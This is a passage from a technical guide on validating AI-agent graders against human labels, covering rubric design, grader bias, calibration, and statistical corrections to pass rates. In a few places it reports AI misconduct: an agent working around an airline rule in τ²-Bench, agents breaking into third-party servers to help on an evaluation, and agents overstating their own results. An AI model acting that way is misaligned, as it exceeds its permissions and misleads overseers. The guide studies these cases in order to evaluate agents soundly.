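| *OSWorld-Pro* | Screenshots of the entire run in one request | 94% of subgoals | 96% of subgoals |

The first two rows show the best of several graders, which slightly inflates the scores. The two studies that compare grader and human agreement on whole phone or assistant runs measure the grader against settled or majority labels, so a score of 91% for the grader and 88% for humans doesn't show that the grader is better than a person.

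Ning and colleagues report high agreement but give no human baseline to compare it with. The result is still plausible, because their grader had the right answers. Once a rubric states that the user wants a table for four at 7:30, both the grader and the human rater only have to check what the agent booked. Jang and colleagues divided their 128 runs among four people, so no run had two raters and agreement between humans could not be measured.

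Lù and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of model graders with code-based rules. They collected 1,302 runs by four web agents on five benchmarks, and six experts judged whether each run had succeeded. They then tested 12 model graders and the benchmarks' own rules. In one task, the agent must find an advertisement for a certain phone and make an offer. A rule that accepts only one particular advertisement will reject an agent that finds another suitable one.

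Such rules found only 56% of the successes that the experts recognized, and the experts considered 16% of the runs that the rules passed to be failures. The model grader with the highest precision, based on GPT-4o, found 83% of the successes, but 30% of the runs it passed were failures.

Dividing the share of successes a grader finds by the share of its passes that are correct gives the number of passes it reports for each real success. At these rates, if experts would count 30 successes in 100 runs, the rules would report about 20 and the GPT-4o grader about 36. All 12 model graders overcounted successes, by 6% to 57%. The agents and most of the graders used models from 2024 or early 2025, so newer graders may do better, but the weakness of fixed rules doesn't depend on how old the grader's model is.

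Lù and colleagues ranked graders by precision, the share of their passes that are correct. Precision is a sensible measure for choosing successful runs to train a model on, where a false success does the most harm, but a poor one for choosing a grader to compare agents. Across the 30 combinations of method and model in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, a grader's precision did not correlate with how closely its ranking of agents matched the human ranking. F1, which combines precision with the share of successful runs the grader passes, had a correlation of 0.90. A very strict grader can have high precision while missing successes, and it may miss more of them for some agents than for others.

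### The final state and the agent's own account

*MM-ToolSandBox* instructs its grader to trust tool results and the database, but not what the agent says about them, because an agent's account of its work is weaker evidence than the final state of the environment.

Showing a grader the final state may not be enough to correct errors in the agent's account. Lù and colleagues varied what a grader based on GPT-4o mini could see besides the agent's reasoning and actions:

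| Final state shown | Share of its passes that were correct | Share of successes found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% |
| Screenshot | 65% | 78% |
| Text version of the page | 62% | 86% |
| Both | 62% | 82% |

The final page helped the grader find more successes, but it barely reduced the proportion of false successes. The grader may have accepted the agent's reasoning even when the page didn't support it, much as the judges in Advani's study gave credit for confident closing language. Lù and colleagues didn't test a grader that saw the page without the reasoning, so this explanation is uncertain.

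The last screen can also lack the evidence the grader needs. An agent may send a message to the wrong person and then return to the home screen, which looks the same as it would after a correct send. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, graders that saw only the last screen and its list of interface elements judged roughly 76% to 84% of runs correctly, depending on the model. The simple grader with screenshots from throughout the run judged roughly 85% to 91% correctly.

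More screenshots help only if the grader can read them. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini reached 91% accuracy with 16 screenshots at a quarter of the original resolution and 87% with 192 at one sixty-fourth. Adding the agent's reasoning to three screenshots raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by less than 2 points and didn't change Qwen2.5-VL's. In such tasks, an evaluator who worries that the agent's reasoning will mislead the grader can probably leave it out with little loss of accuracy.

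A check of the final database has limits too. *MM-ToolSandBox* scores how closely the database matches the expected result, from 0 to 1. It also has a model grader apply five criteria: whether the agent completed the task, followed the detailed instructions, used tools properly, avoided side effects, and got the facts right. About half of the runs that scored at least 0.8 on the database check failed at least one criterion. For example, an agent may create the right calendar event but leave behind a wrong one from an earlier attempt. GPT-5.4 had a slightly better average database score than Claude 4.5 Opus (0.865 against 0.848) but passed all five criteria less often (41.5% against 48.8%).

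The strict rule may also explain part of this grader's severity. On the 100 runs that people labelled, the grader wrongly failed 12 of the 44 good runs (27%) but wrongly passed only 2 of the 56 bad ones. With five criteria and independent errors, wrongly failing each criterion 6% of the time would fail 27% of good runs. But the rubric doesn't always make a grader severe. With the same prompt, Qwen 3.5-397B wrongly failed 3 good runs and wrongly passed 10 bad ones.

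These graders agree with people about equally often but give different success rates. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on 86% of the runs and passed 34% of them, while Qwen agreed on 87% and passed 51%. People passed 44%. On the whole benchmark, Claude 4.5 Opus had a success rate of 49% with the Sonnet grader and 59% with the Qwen grader. The graders ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so a reader can rely on the ranking more than on the rates.

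### Judging each step

A verdict on each step shows where a run went wrong, but it asks more of the grader. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the grader had to decide which subgoal a step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. The measure is macro-F1, which PaperBench and ProfBench had also used. It scores each judgement only where the grader got the preceding one right. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting:

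| Judgement | Grader | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal the step was aimed at | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Whether the subgoal was feasible | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Whether the step made progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Whether the step completed the subgoal | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The grader judged completion almost as well as a person, but did much worse on feasibility and progress. Feasibility is hard to judge from a run because a menu option the agent didn't find may be in another submenu. People also agreed less with each other on these two questions, but a human kappa of about 0.85 for feasibility shows that people can find an answer in most cases.

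GPT-5.6 Sol judged subgoals infeasible less often than people did, and more reasoning widened the gap. People judged subgoals infeasible in 15.3% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the model without reasoning and 5.1% with the most reasoning. A developer who relied on the model's verdicts would blame the agent for failures that the environment made inevitable. The step-level grader is good enough to measure agents' progress but less useful for explaining why they stop.

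The separate criteria in *MM-ToolSandBox* offer a simpler way to diagnose failures. In 53% of Claude 4.5 Opus's failures, the grader found that the agent had completed the right workflow but with wrong facts, usually because it had misread an image. This suggests a problem with vision rather than planning. But people checked only the overall verdicts, so the accuracy of these explanations is less certain than that of the pass rate.

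### Larger graders and graders from the agent's own family

It might seem safest to use the strongest available model as a grader, provided it doesn't come from the same company as the agent. The evidence supports neither rule consistently. Jang and colleagues had six models grade the same 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6:

| Grader | Kappa with people | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35% |
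| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20% |

GPT-5.4 did worse than its smaller version. It failed 27 runs that people had passed and passed only one that they had failed. The other differences are less reliable, since a kappa of 0.77 on 128 runs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.66 to 0.88. The table shows that a larger model isn't always a better grader, but it doesn't establish which of the top five is best.

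The two Claude graders didn't favour the Claude agent. Opus 4.6 passed fewer of its own runs than four of the other graders did. Jang and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.4 Mini graded agents based on OpenAI's models leniently. Gemini 3 Flash passed more of those agents' runs than GPT-5.4 Mini did in all four comparisons, by 1 to 7 points.

*MM-ToolSandBox* gives a different result. Its Qwen grader scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher on average than a Gemini grader did, but scored other agents only 1.3 points higher. The Claude grader showed no such preference for Claude agents. The Qwen result could mean that the grader favours its own family, or that the Gemini grader is too strict with Qwen agents. Comparing two graders can't distinguish these explanations. An evaluator would need human labels for agents from several families, to compare how far the grader's scores differ from the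 human labels for each family.

Those labels are useful even when nobody suspects favouritism. The grader that Jang and colleagues chose had a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6, but 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two figures come from only 32 runs each, so the real differences may be smaller. Still, an evaluator who has checked a grader on one agent shouldn't assume that it works equally well on another.

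### A run that breaks the rubric but helps the customer

Anthropic describes a τ²-Bench case in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a solution the test's designers hadn't expected. A customer wanted to change a flight booked with a basic economy ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow changes to such tickets, so the agent was supposed to refuse. Claude noticed that the policy did allow the customer to upgrade to a different cabin, and that the new ticket could then be changed, so it upgraded the booking and changed the flight. It failed the test, although Anthropic considered this a better result for the customer.

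The verdict depends on which criterion the grader applies:

| Criterion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent refused the change, as the test expected | Fail |
| The written policy allowed each action | Pass |
| The customer got the flight they needed | Pass |
| The agent respected the purpose of the restriction | Depends on what the airline intended |

The last criterion is difficult to grade because the policy doesn't state why the airline restricts basic economy tickets. If the aim is to make customers pay more for flexibility, the agent did nothing wrong, because the customer paid for the upgrade. If the aim is to prevent any change after the ticket is sold, the agent exploited a gap in the policy. A more capable grader could detect the gap, but it couldn't find the airline's intention in the policy. Human raters would face the same difficulty, and might disagree depending on whether they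 thought about the customer or the airline.

Even so, a grader shouldn't pass every run with a good outcome. *OSWorld-Pro* cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into third-party servers for restricted information that would help them on an evaluation. An agent can also please one customer by breaking a rule that protects others, for instance by skipping an identity check for someone who turns out to be the account's owner. Departing from the sequence of actions a test expects is different from breaking a rule the agent had to follow, so a rubric should have separate criteria for them.

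In the flight case, the evaluator should keep the original verdict and flag the run for review, then ask the airline whether it accepts the upgrade route. If the airline accepts it, the evaluator should change the expected outcome and rescore every agent's runs on that task, because changing only Opus 4.5's verdict could deny another agent credit it had also earned. If the airline doesn't accept the route, the airline should close the gap in its policy, and the original run should not count as a policy violation, because the agent followed the rules it had.

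## Building a human-labelled set and tuning the grader

Evaluators use human-labelled runs to measure how well a grader applies a rubric and to improve the grader. Both activities are called "calibration", as is a third, and the three are easy to confuse.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

- **Tuning:** the evaluator revises the grader's prompt until its verdicts agree with human labels.
- **Correction:** the evaluator estimates how often the grader errs in each direction, and uses these rates to adjust the reported score.
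- **Confidence calibration:** the evaluator makes the grader's stated confidence match how often it is right. Of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should match the human label.

Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others:

| What the evaluator has achieved | Example of a grader with only this property |
|---|---|
| Tuning | It agrees with people on 95% of runs, but it claims 100% confidence in every verdict, and nobody knows which way its errors fall |
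| Correction | It is wrong on 30% of runs and always sure of itself, but the evaluator knows both error rates well enough to adjust the pass rate |
| Confidence calibration | It is right on 70% of runs and states 70% confidence every time, but nobody has measured its errors on passing and failing runs separately |

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) reports results for model judges that pick the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4-turbo matched the human choice on 72% of pairs, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 22 percentage points. Mistral-7B, with a better method of estimating confidence, matched the human choice on 68% of pairs, but its gap was about 8 points.

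The next section covers correction. All three start from the same human labels.

### Choosing runs to label

A random sample of runs represents the agent's ordinary work but may contain too few failures to estimate specificity well, so the evaluator can add runs that are more likely to have failed. Husain and Shankar's guide for practitioners, *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals* (2025), suggests looking at runs with complaints, unusually long runs, and samples from each type of user or request.

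The evaluator must record how likely each run was to enter the sample. Suppose a first version of the grader passes 900 of the shop's 1,000 runs and fails 100, and people label 50 runs from each group. They fail 5 of the 50 runs that the grader passed, and pass 10 of the 50 that it failed. Each labelled run from the first group represents 18 runs (900 / 50), and each from the second represents 2 (100 / 50). These weights change the results:

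| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Human pass rate | 55% | 83% |
| Agreement | 85% | 89% |
| Specificity | 89% | 47% |

The grader misses more than half of the failures, because an estimated 90 of the 170 are among the 900 runs it passed. Without weights, it seems to catch nearly nine in ten. The estimate of 90 depends on only five labelled runs, so an evaluator who needs a precise figure should label more of the runs that the grader passed.

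Weights can't fix a sample that excludes some runs entirely. *Large Language Model Hacking*, a 2025 study of automated text annotation, describes labelling only the items the model is least confident about. This finds difficult cases but misses the grader's confident mistakes. Another strategy in the study favours items with a high predicted chance of error but picks 10% of the sample at random, so every item has some chance of selection.

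An evaluator can also collect fewer human labels for the kinds of work the grader judges reliably. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that this saves the most labelling when the grader's reliability differs widely between kinds of work.

Researchers sometimes balance a sample. For the validation described earlier, Huang and colleagues took 15 items from each of nine models and spread them across the judge's possible scores. They point out that the resulting statistics describe the judge's reliability on this sample, not its average agreement on the benchmark's ordinary output.

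Oversampling can also distort a grader that learns from the labels. *aipsy-judge* (2026) trained a grader of chatbots' psychological safety after tripling the number of failures in the training data. Most of these failures involved bad advice or crossed boundaries, so the grader learned to fail chatbots on those two criteria indiscriminately. Oversampling only the rarer kinds of failure solved the problem.

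### Raters and blind labelling

Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies appoint one expert to decide what counts as good work. At the shop, this might be the head of customer support. A single expert applies a more consistent standard than a group and understands the business better than outside annotators. But if only one person labels the runs and the grader disagrees with them, the evaluator can't tell whether the grader is wrong or the label reflects the expert's personal view. A second person should label a random part of the set independently, for example 60 of 200 runs. The expert should also relabel some runs a few weeks later without seeing the earlier labels, because people's standards can shift. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports such shifts between rounds among people evaluating chatbot answers. These people also relied on the answers' length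 and number of references, and merged several criteria into a few overall impressions. Labelling each criterion separately makes this merging easier to detect.

Raters need the same evidence as the grader, as in *MM-ToolSandBox*, but shouldn't see its verdict. Thakur and colleagues found higher agreement when raters saw GPT-4o's label first, but differences in topic may have contributed. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) avoided this problem in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, an experiment with 410 annotators. In the main test, each annotator labelled the themes in about 20 of 200 quotes from community conversations, and five people labelled each quote in each condition. Some saw only the quote, while others also saw themes suggested by a language model.

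The annotators often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used these labels to score the model, its measured performance rose significantly, even though the model had not improved. The suggestions didn't save time either, although they made the annotators more confident. Themes in conversations are more subjective than many rubric criteria, so the effect may be smaller for a question such as whether the agent checked the customer's identity. But blind labelling takes little extra effort, so there is little reason to risk biasing the labels. The evaluator should also hide from the annotators which model produced each run.

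### Separate labels for tuning and testing

The evaluator divides the labelled runs into a tuning set, used to revise the grader's prompt, and a held-out set, which is not used until the prompt is final. All runs of the same task should go into the same set. Otherwise, the grader may do well on the held-out set only because the evaluator has already fixed its mistakes on nearly identical runs. Any labelled examples in the prompt must come from the tuning set.

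Tuning begins with the runs on which the grader and the raters disagree. If the grader accepted the agent's claim that "the refund has been issued" when the tool returned "pending", the evaluator might add a definition of "pending" to the prompt. If the rater overlooked the tool result, the label needs correcting instead. Rechecking only the disagreements can bias the labels in the grader's favour, because it leaves errors shared by the grader and the rater uncorrected. The evaluator should therefore recheck some of the agreements too.

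Repeated revision inflates agreement on the tuning set even if the prompt never improves. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, each of which would agree with people on 80% of runs in the long run. Some will do better than others on the tuning set by luck. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score, on average:

| Runs in the tuning set | Agreement of the best prompt on the tuning set | Agreement on new runs |
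|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 80% |
| 100 | 87% | 80% |
| 540 | 83% | 80% |

In practice, versions of a prompt share many errors, which reduces this effect. But writing a new rule for every disagreement can do much more damage, since such rules may fit the tuning set almost perfectly and fail on other examples.

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a judge that scored, from 1 to 5, how faithfully a sentence expressed a set of facts. They labelled 540 sentences for tuning and 108 as a held-out set, without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models that wrote the sentences. They revised the prompt using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, then gave the final version to other models as well. These were the weighted kappas with the human labels:

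| Judge | Tuning set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 |

Only DeepSeek, the model used for tuning, did much worse on the held-out set than on the tuning set. Kochelka and colleagues suggest overfitting, which is the most likely explanation, but a kappa from 108 items can easily be off by 0.15, so chance may explain part of the drop. DeepSeek was also the weakest judge on the tuning set, so changing the model helped far more than another prompt revision probably would have. However, the comparison is somewhat biased against DeepSeek because Kochelka and colleagues used its initial scores to balance both samples, which probably overrepresented its mistakes.

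Held-out sets are sometimes too small to be useful. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge that was tuned on 20 labelled samples and tested on 10. Its average alignment with people, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. With ten samples, a few changed scores could produce this improvement. Husain and Shankar recommend at least 100 labelled examples for each model grader, and the confidence intervals given earlier suggest that even 100 is modest. If the evaluator revises the prompt after seeing the held-out results, that set has become a tuning set, and a fair test needs newly labelled examples.

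Growing agreement among graders isn't evidence that tuning has worked. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested a cheaper way to tune graders without people: rewriting any criterion on which several of them disagree. They used five graders from three companies and fixed their hypotheses in advance. On a set of news summaries, rewriting the most disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the graders (alpha) by 0.069, but their agreement with experts didn't measurably change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, 95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved by the standard the study had set. Han and Kim didn't test rewriting based on human labels, so their study doesn't show how much those labels would have helped.

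### When the criteria change

People often revise their standard as they read outputs, although tuning assumes that their labels express a fixed one. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this "criteria drift". They asked nine practitioners to use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes graders for those criteria while the user marks outputs as good or bad. The outputs were lists of well-known people, organizations and other entities that GPT-3.5-turbo had extracted from tweets.

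The participants' criteria drifted in two ways. Some participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and some also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of them also mentioned twice that they had given a bad grade to be consistent with their earlier grades, not because they thought the output was bad.

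If a rater changes a criterion partway through labelling, the earlier labels may be wrong under the new version. Suppose a rater loosens a criterion after labelling 60 of 100 runs, and the new version would reverse 10 of those 60 labels. A grader that applied the new version perfectly would then agree with only 90 of the 100 labels, and tuning it to match the other 10 would make it less accurate.

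The remedy is to expect the criteria to drift and let most of the drift happen early. Raters can read a first batch of runs before they settle the criteria (one participant wished the tool had made everyone look at 20 examples first). The evaluator then records which version of the criteria was used for each label. When a criterion changes, raters revisit every earlier run that the change could affect, including runs on which they agreed with the grader. They should label the held-out set only once the criteria are stable. If reading that set exposes another problem with the criteria, they need to relabel all of it under the revised wording.

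Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because participants in their study adapted them to the outputs they saw. A new model may make new kinds of mistakes and cause more drift. The study can't show how common drift is, since it covered nine people in sessions of about an hour, most of them working on the same task. But Shankar, writing with Husain, also cites drift as a reason not to automate prompt tuning too early. An automatic tool can only improve agreement with the criteria it is given, and can't discover that one is missing.

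Drift isn't always an improvement. A rater who sees many agents skip the identity check may start to treat the omission as normal, so the shop should change a policy-based criterion only if the policy changes. Raters can reasonably revise a criterion about tone or clarity as they see more examples. When comparing two agents, however, they must judge both by the same version of each criterion, or a change in the criterion could look like a difference between the agents.

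### Pass or fail, or a graded scale

Husain and Shankar recommend pass-or-fail labels. They argue that annotators disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and often choose a middle score to avoid deciding. To measure gradual progress, they suggest several binary checks, such as whether an answer includes each of five expected facts.

They also argue that a graded scale needs larger samples to detect a difference. This is true if the extra points on the scale are mostly noise. Otherwise the reverse is usually true, because reducing a score to pass or fail discards information. In a simple model where scores follow a bell curve, an evaluator who splits them at the median needs about 57% more runs to detect the same small difference between agents.

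On the tuning set used by Kochelka and colleagues, Kimi K3 gave exactly the same score as the human label for 66% of sentences and was within one point for 88%. If 4 is the lowest passing score, a difference between 3 and 4 matters a great deal, while a difference between 4 and 5 may not.

Pass or fail is the better default for most agent criteria, since they usually concern a definite requirement, such as whether the final message reported the refund's status correctly. A scale is more useful for qualities such as clarity, if each score has a description and an example and raters agree on how to use the scale. An evaluator can convert graded labels to pass or fail later, but can't do the reverse.

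### Confidence, abstention and escalation

Even a well-tuned grader will be unsure about some runs. If its confidence is informative, the evaluator can accept the confident verdicts and send the other runs to a stronger grader or a person. Jung and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee for this arrangement. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement, α (alpha, unrelated to Krippendorff's), and the method finds a confidence threshold, λ (lambda), such that

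P(grader's choice = majority human choice | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted risk that an unlucky labelled sample sets the threshold too low. For example, if α is 0.15 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the judge agrees with people at least 85% of the time above the chosen threshold.

The method works as follows:

1. People label a sample of items. Most of the experiments used 500.
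2. The judge gives a verdict and a confidence for each item.
3. Starting from a very high threshold, the method counts the disagreements among the items above it, and calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate.
4. It lowers the threshold in steps for as long as this limit stays at or below α, and keeps the last threshold that met the condition.

The upper limit makes the method conservative. With a 90% agreement target and δ at 0.1, a threshold that accepts 200 labelled items qualifies only if the grader disagrees with the human labels on at most 14 of them (93% agreement). A threshold that accepts only 50 items is allowed at most one disagreement (98% agreement).

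The threshold is useful only if confidence separates reliable verdicts from unreliable ones. Jung and colleagues found that judges were overconfident, whether they stated their confidence directly or it was taken from the probability they assigned to their answer. Their method, "Simulated Annotators", runs the judge several times, typically five, each time with a few example choices from a different person. The confidence is the average probability of the winning choice across these runs, so it falls when the simulated people disagree. This reduced GPT-4-turbo's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 22 points to 10.

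To save money, the method first asks a cheap model, and moves to a stronger one only if the cheap model's confidence is below its threshold. If the strongest model is also unsure, the method abstains. Jung and colleagues tested this on chatbot conversations using Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They also tried a harder version, in which the answers for setting the threshold and the answers for testing it came from different models:

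| Target agreement | Pairs judged | Pairs judged when the answers came from new models |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 79% | 72% |
| 85% | 63% | 55% |
| 90% | 48% | 32% |

GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all pairs. The method met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, consistent with the minimum of 90% guaranteed at δ = 0.1. A simpler method, which chose the lowest threshold with 85% agreement on the labelled sample, succeeded only 54% of the time with GPT-4. At that target, using one simulated person cost about two thirds as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair, while using five cost nearly three times as much.

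The guarantee holds only if the labelled items are independent draws from the same population as the items the judge will later grade. The search also assumes that disagreement generally rises as the threshold falls. In experiments on one kind of conversation, the method still met its targets with new models, but a new agent or a changed shop policy could invalidate the threshold. The method guarantees agreement with people, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that people share.

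Jung and colleagues tested only choices between two answers, and pass/fail verdicts raise a further problem. If 90% of an agent's runs pass, a grader that confidently passes every run meets a 90% agreement target without catching any failures. An evaluator should therefore set separate targets for the runs the grader passes and the runs it fails.

The accepted runs are also not typical. In the conversation data, people agreed with each other less on the pairs where the method abstained (82%) than on the others (90%). A pass rate based only on accepted runs would therefore leave out many difficult cases. People need to label the abstentions, or at least a random sample of them, and the evaluator must include these labels in the score.

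### Calibration within groups

A grader's confidence can be accurate on average but wrong for particular kinds of work. Suppose a grader compares pairs of answers and gives 100 verdicts, each with 80% confidence, and people agree with 80 of them. If 50 of those verdicts favour the longer answer and people agree with only 34 (68%), the grader is overconfident when it picks the longer answer. It is underconfident in the other 50, where people agree with 46 (92%).

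Scores can have the same problem. Kimi K3, the judge that Kochelka and colleagues chose, scored sentences based on true facts 0.35 points higher than people did, but sentences based on altered facts only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is nearly four times the 0.049-point penalty for altered facts found in the judge's scores in the main experiment. The penalty could therefore come entirely from the judge's uneven leniency, even though its overall agreement with people was good.

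*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration, which requires a judge's confidence to match the human labels within many groups at once. CallM takes the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of the difference between the two answers being compared. It uses human labels to search for groups of pairs in which the confidence is too high or too low, and adjusts the confidence for those groups. The evaluator can name groups in advance, such as pairs in which one answer is longer, but CallM can also find others itself.

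On five datasets, CallM reduced the typical calibration error for groups based on the answers' order by about 64%, compared with at most 36% for the other methods. The reductions were 60% versus 22% for groups based on length, and 46% versus 31% for groups based on which company's model wrote the answers. The judge's accuracy also rose by 4.6 percentage points on average. Naming the groups in advance reduced the errors further.

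However, the largest datasets used to test CallM had tens of thousands of human choices. CallM did worse than another method in 3 of 14 comparisons, all on the two smallest datasets. On the smallest, with 709 pairs, the error for answer order was still about 13%, compared with 3% on the largest. Errors are hard to estimate in small groups, so a few hundred labelled runs are probably too few for an automatic search for unknown ones. Like the method in *Trust or Escalate*, CallM has been tested only on choices between two answers. The adjusted judge also inherits the raters' preferences, including any preference for longer answers regardless of quality.

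An evaluator with a few hundred labels can instead choose two or three important groups in advance, such as long conversations or runs by each agent, and compare the grader's error rates across them on the held-out set.

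## Correcting a reported score with human labels

An evaluator can use human labels on some of an agent's runs to correct the pass rate that a model grader reports for the rest. In the example for this section, the shop's grader judges 1,000 runs and passes 660 of them, a raw pass rate of 66%. People label a separate random sample of 200 runs, which the grader also judges:

| | Grader: pass | Grader: fail | Total |
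|---|---|---|---|
| Human label: pass | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Human label: fail | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 132 | 68 | 200 |

The grader's sensitivity is 108 / 120, or 0.9, and its specificity is 56 / 80, or 0.7. If we treat the human labels as correct for now, every method below puts the agent's true pass rate at 60%. The methods differ in how precise that estimate is, and in what happens when their assumptions fail.

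### Why the raw pass rate is biased

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 runs are good. The grader passes 540 of them, and also passes 120 of the 400 bad runs, which makes 660. It wrongly passes 120 runs and wrongly fails only 60, so its pass rate is 6 points too high. In general:

raw rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The direction of the bias depends on how good the agent is, because an agent with many bad runs gives the grader more chances to pass one wrongly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the true rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out:

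(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

For this grader, the raw rate equals the true rate when the true rate is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. The raw rate is too high for agents below 75% and too low for agents above it. An agent with a true rate of 20% gets a raw rate of 42%, and one with a true rate of 90% gets 84%. The grader also makes agents look more alike than they are, since a true improvement of 10 percentage points raises the raw rate by only 6.

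Grading more runs doesn't correct the bias. In the example, a standard 95% confidence interval around the raw rate of 66% runs from 63% to 69%. This excludes the true rate, and more runs would only narrow the interval. When Lee and colleagues simulated a grader with these error rates, such intervals almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the errors happened to cancel.

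### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this bias in 1978, for medical screening tests. It comes from rearranging the equation for the raw rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

raw rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing gives

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

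In the example, this is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 0.36 / 0.6, which is 60%. The denominator is the difference between how often the grader passes a good run (90%) and how often it passes a bad one (30%). If the two rates were equal, the grader's verdicts would carry no information about quality and the formula would divide by zero. If they are close, the formula magnifies small errors in its inputs.

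The evaluator has only estimates of the raw rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, and all three add uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here r is the raw rate, t the corrected rate, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity, n the number of graded runs, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of labelled runs that human labellers marked as fail and pass. The three terms in the example are 0.00022 for the raw rate, 0.00042 for specificity and 0.00027 for sensitivity. They add up to 0.00091, and dividing by 0.6² gives 0.00254. The square root of this is the standard error, 0.0504, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 9.9 points.

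The interval therefore runs from about 50% to 70%. Three quarters of the variance comes from the labelled runs, so even an unlimited number of graded runs would reduce the margin only to 8.6 points. Lee and colleagues also recommend adding a few imaginary successes and failures to each estimate, because the simple formula gives intervals that are too narrow in small samples. With 200 labels, this adjustment hardly changes the interval.

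The 9.9-point margin is wider than the margin from the human labels alone. Human labelers passed 120 of the 200 runs, or 60%, which gives a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or 6.8 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when their correction beats the human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85, even with unlimited graded runs and an agent that passes half the time. If both are 0.9, the correction helps only when the agent's true pass rate is between about 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

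### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the grader's average on the graded runs and adds the average difference between the human label and the grader's verdict on the labelled runs:

estimate = grader's rate on the graded runs + (human rate − grader's rate on the labelled runs)

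The corrected score is 66% + (60% − 66%), or 60%. Its variance is the sum of two parts. The first comes from the grader's pass rate on the 1,000 runs and is 0.66 × 0.34 / 1,000, or 0.00022. The second comes from the human-minus-grader difference, which is 0 when the two agree, 1 when the grader wrongly fails a run and −1 when it wrongly passes one. They disagree on 36 of the 200 human-labeled runs (18%), and the mean difference is −0.06, so the variance of the difference is 0.18 − 0.06², or 0.1764. Dividing by 200 gives 0.00088. The total variance is 0.0011, which gives a 95% margin of error of 6.5 points.

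That is only slightly better than the 6.8 points from human labels alone, and with a worse grader it would be wider. The tuned version, often called PPI++, avoids this by giving the grader a weight that reflects its usefulness:

estimate = human rate + weight × (grader's rate on the graded runs − grader's rate on the labelled runs)

A weight of 0 ignores the grader, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned method. With a random labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula also reduces to this form, with a weight of 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The four methods therefore differ only in their weight:

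| Method | Weight | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 60% | 6.8 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.53 | 60% | 5.6 points |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 1 | 60% | 6.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 60% | 9.9 points |

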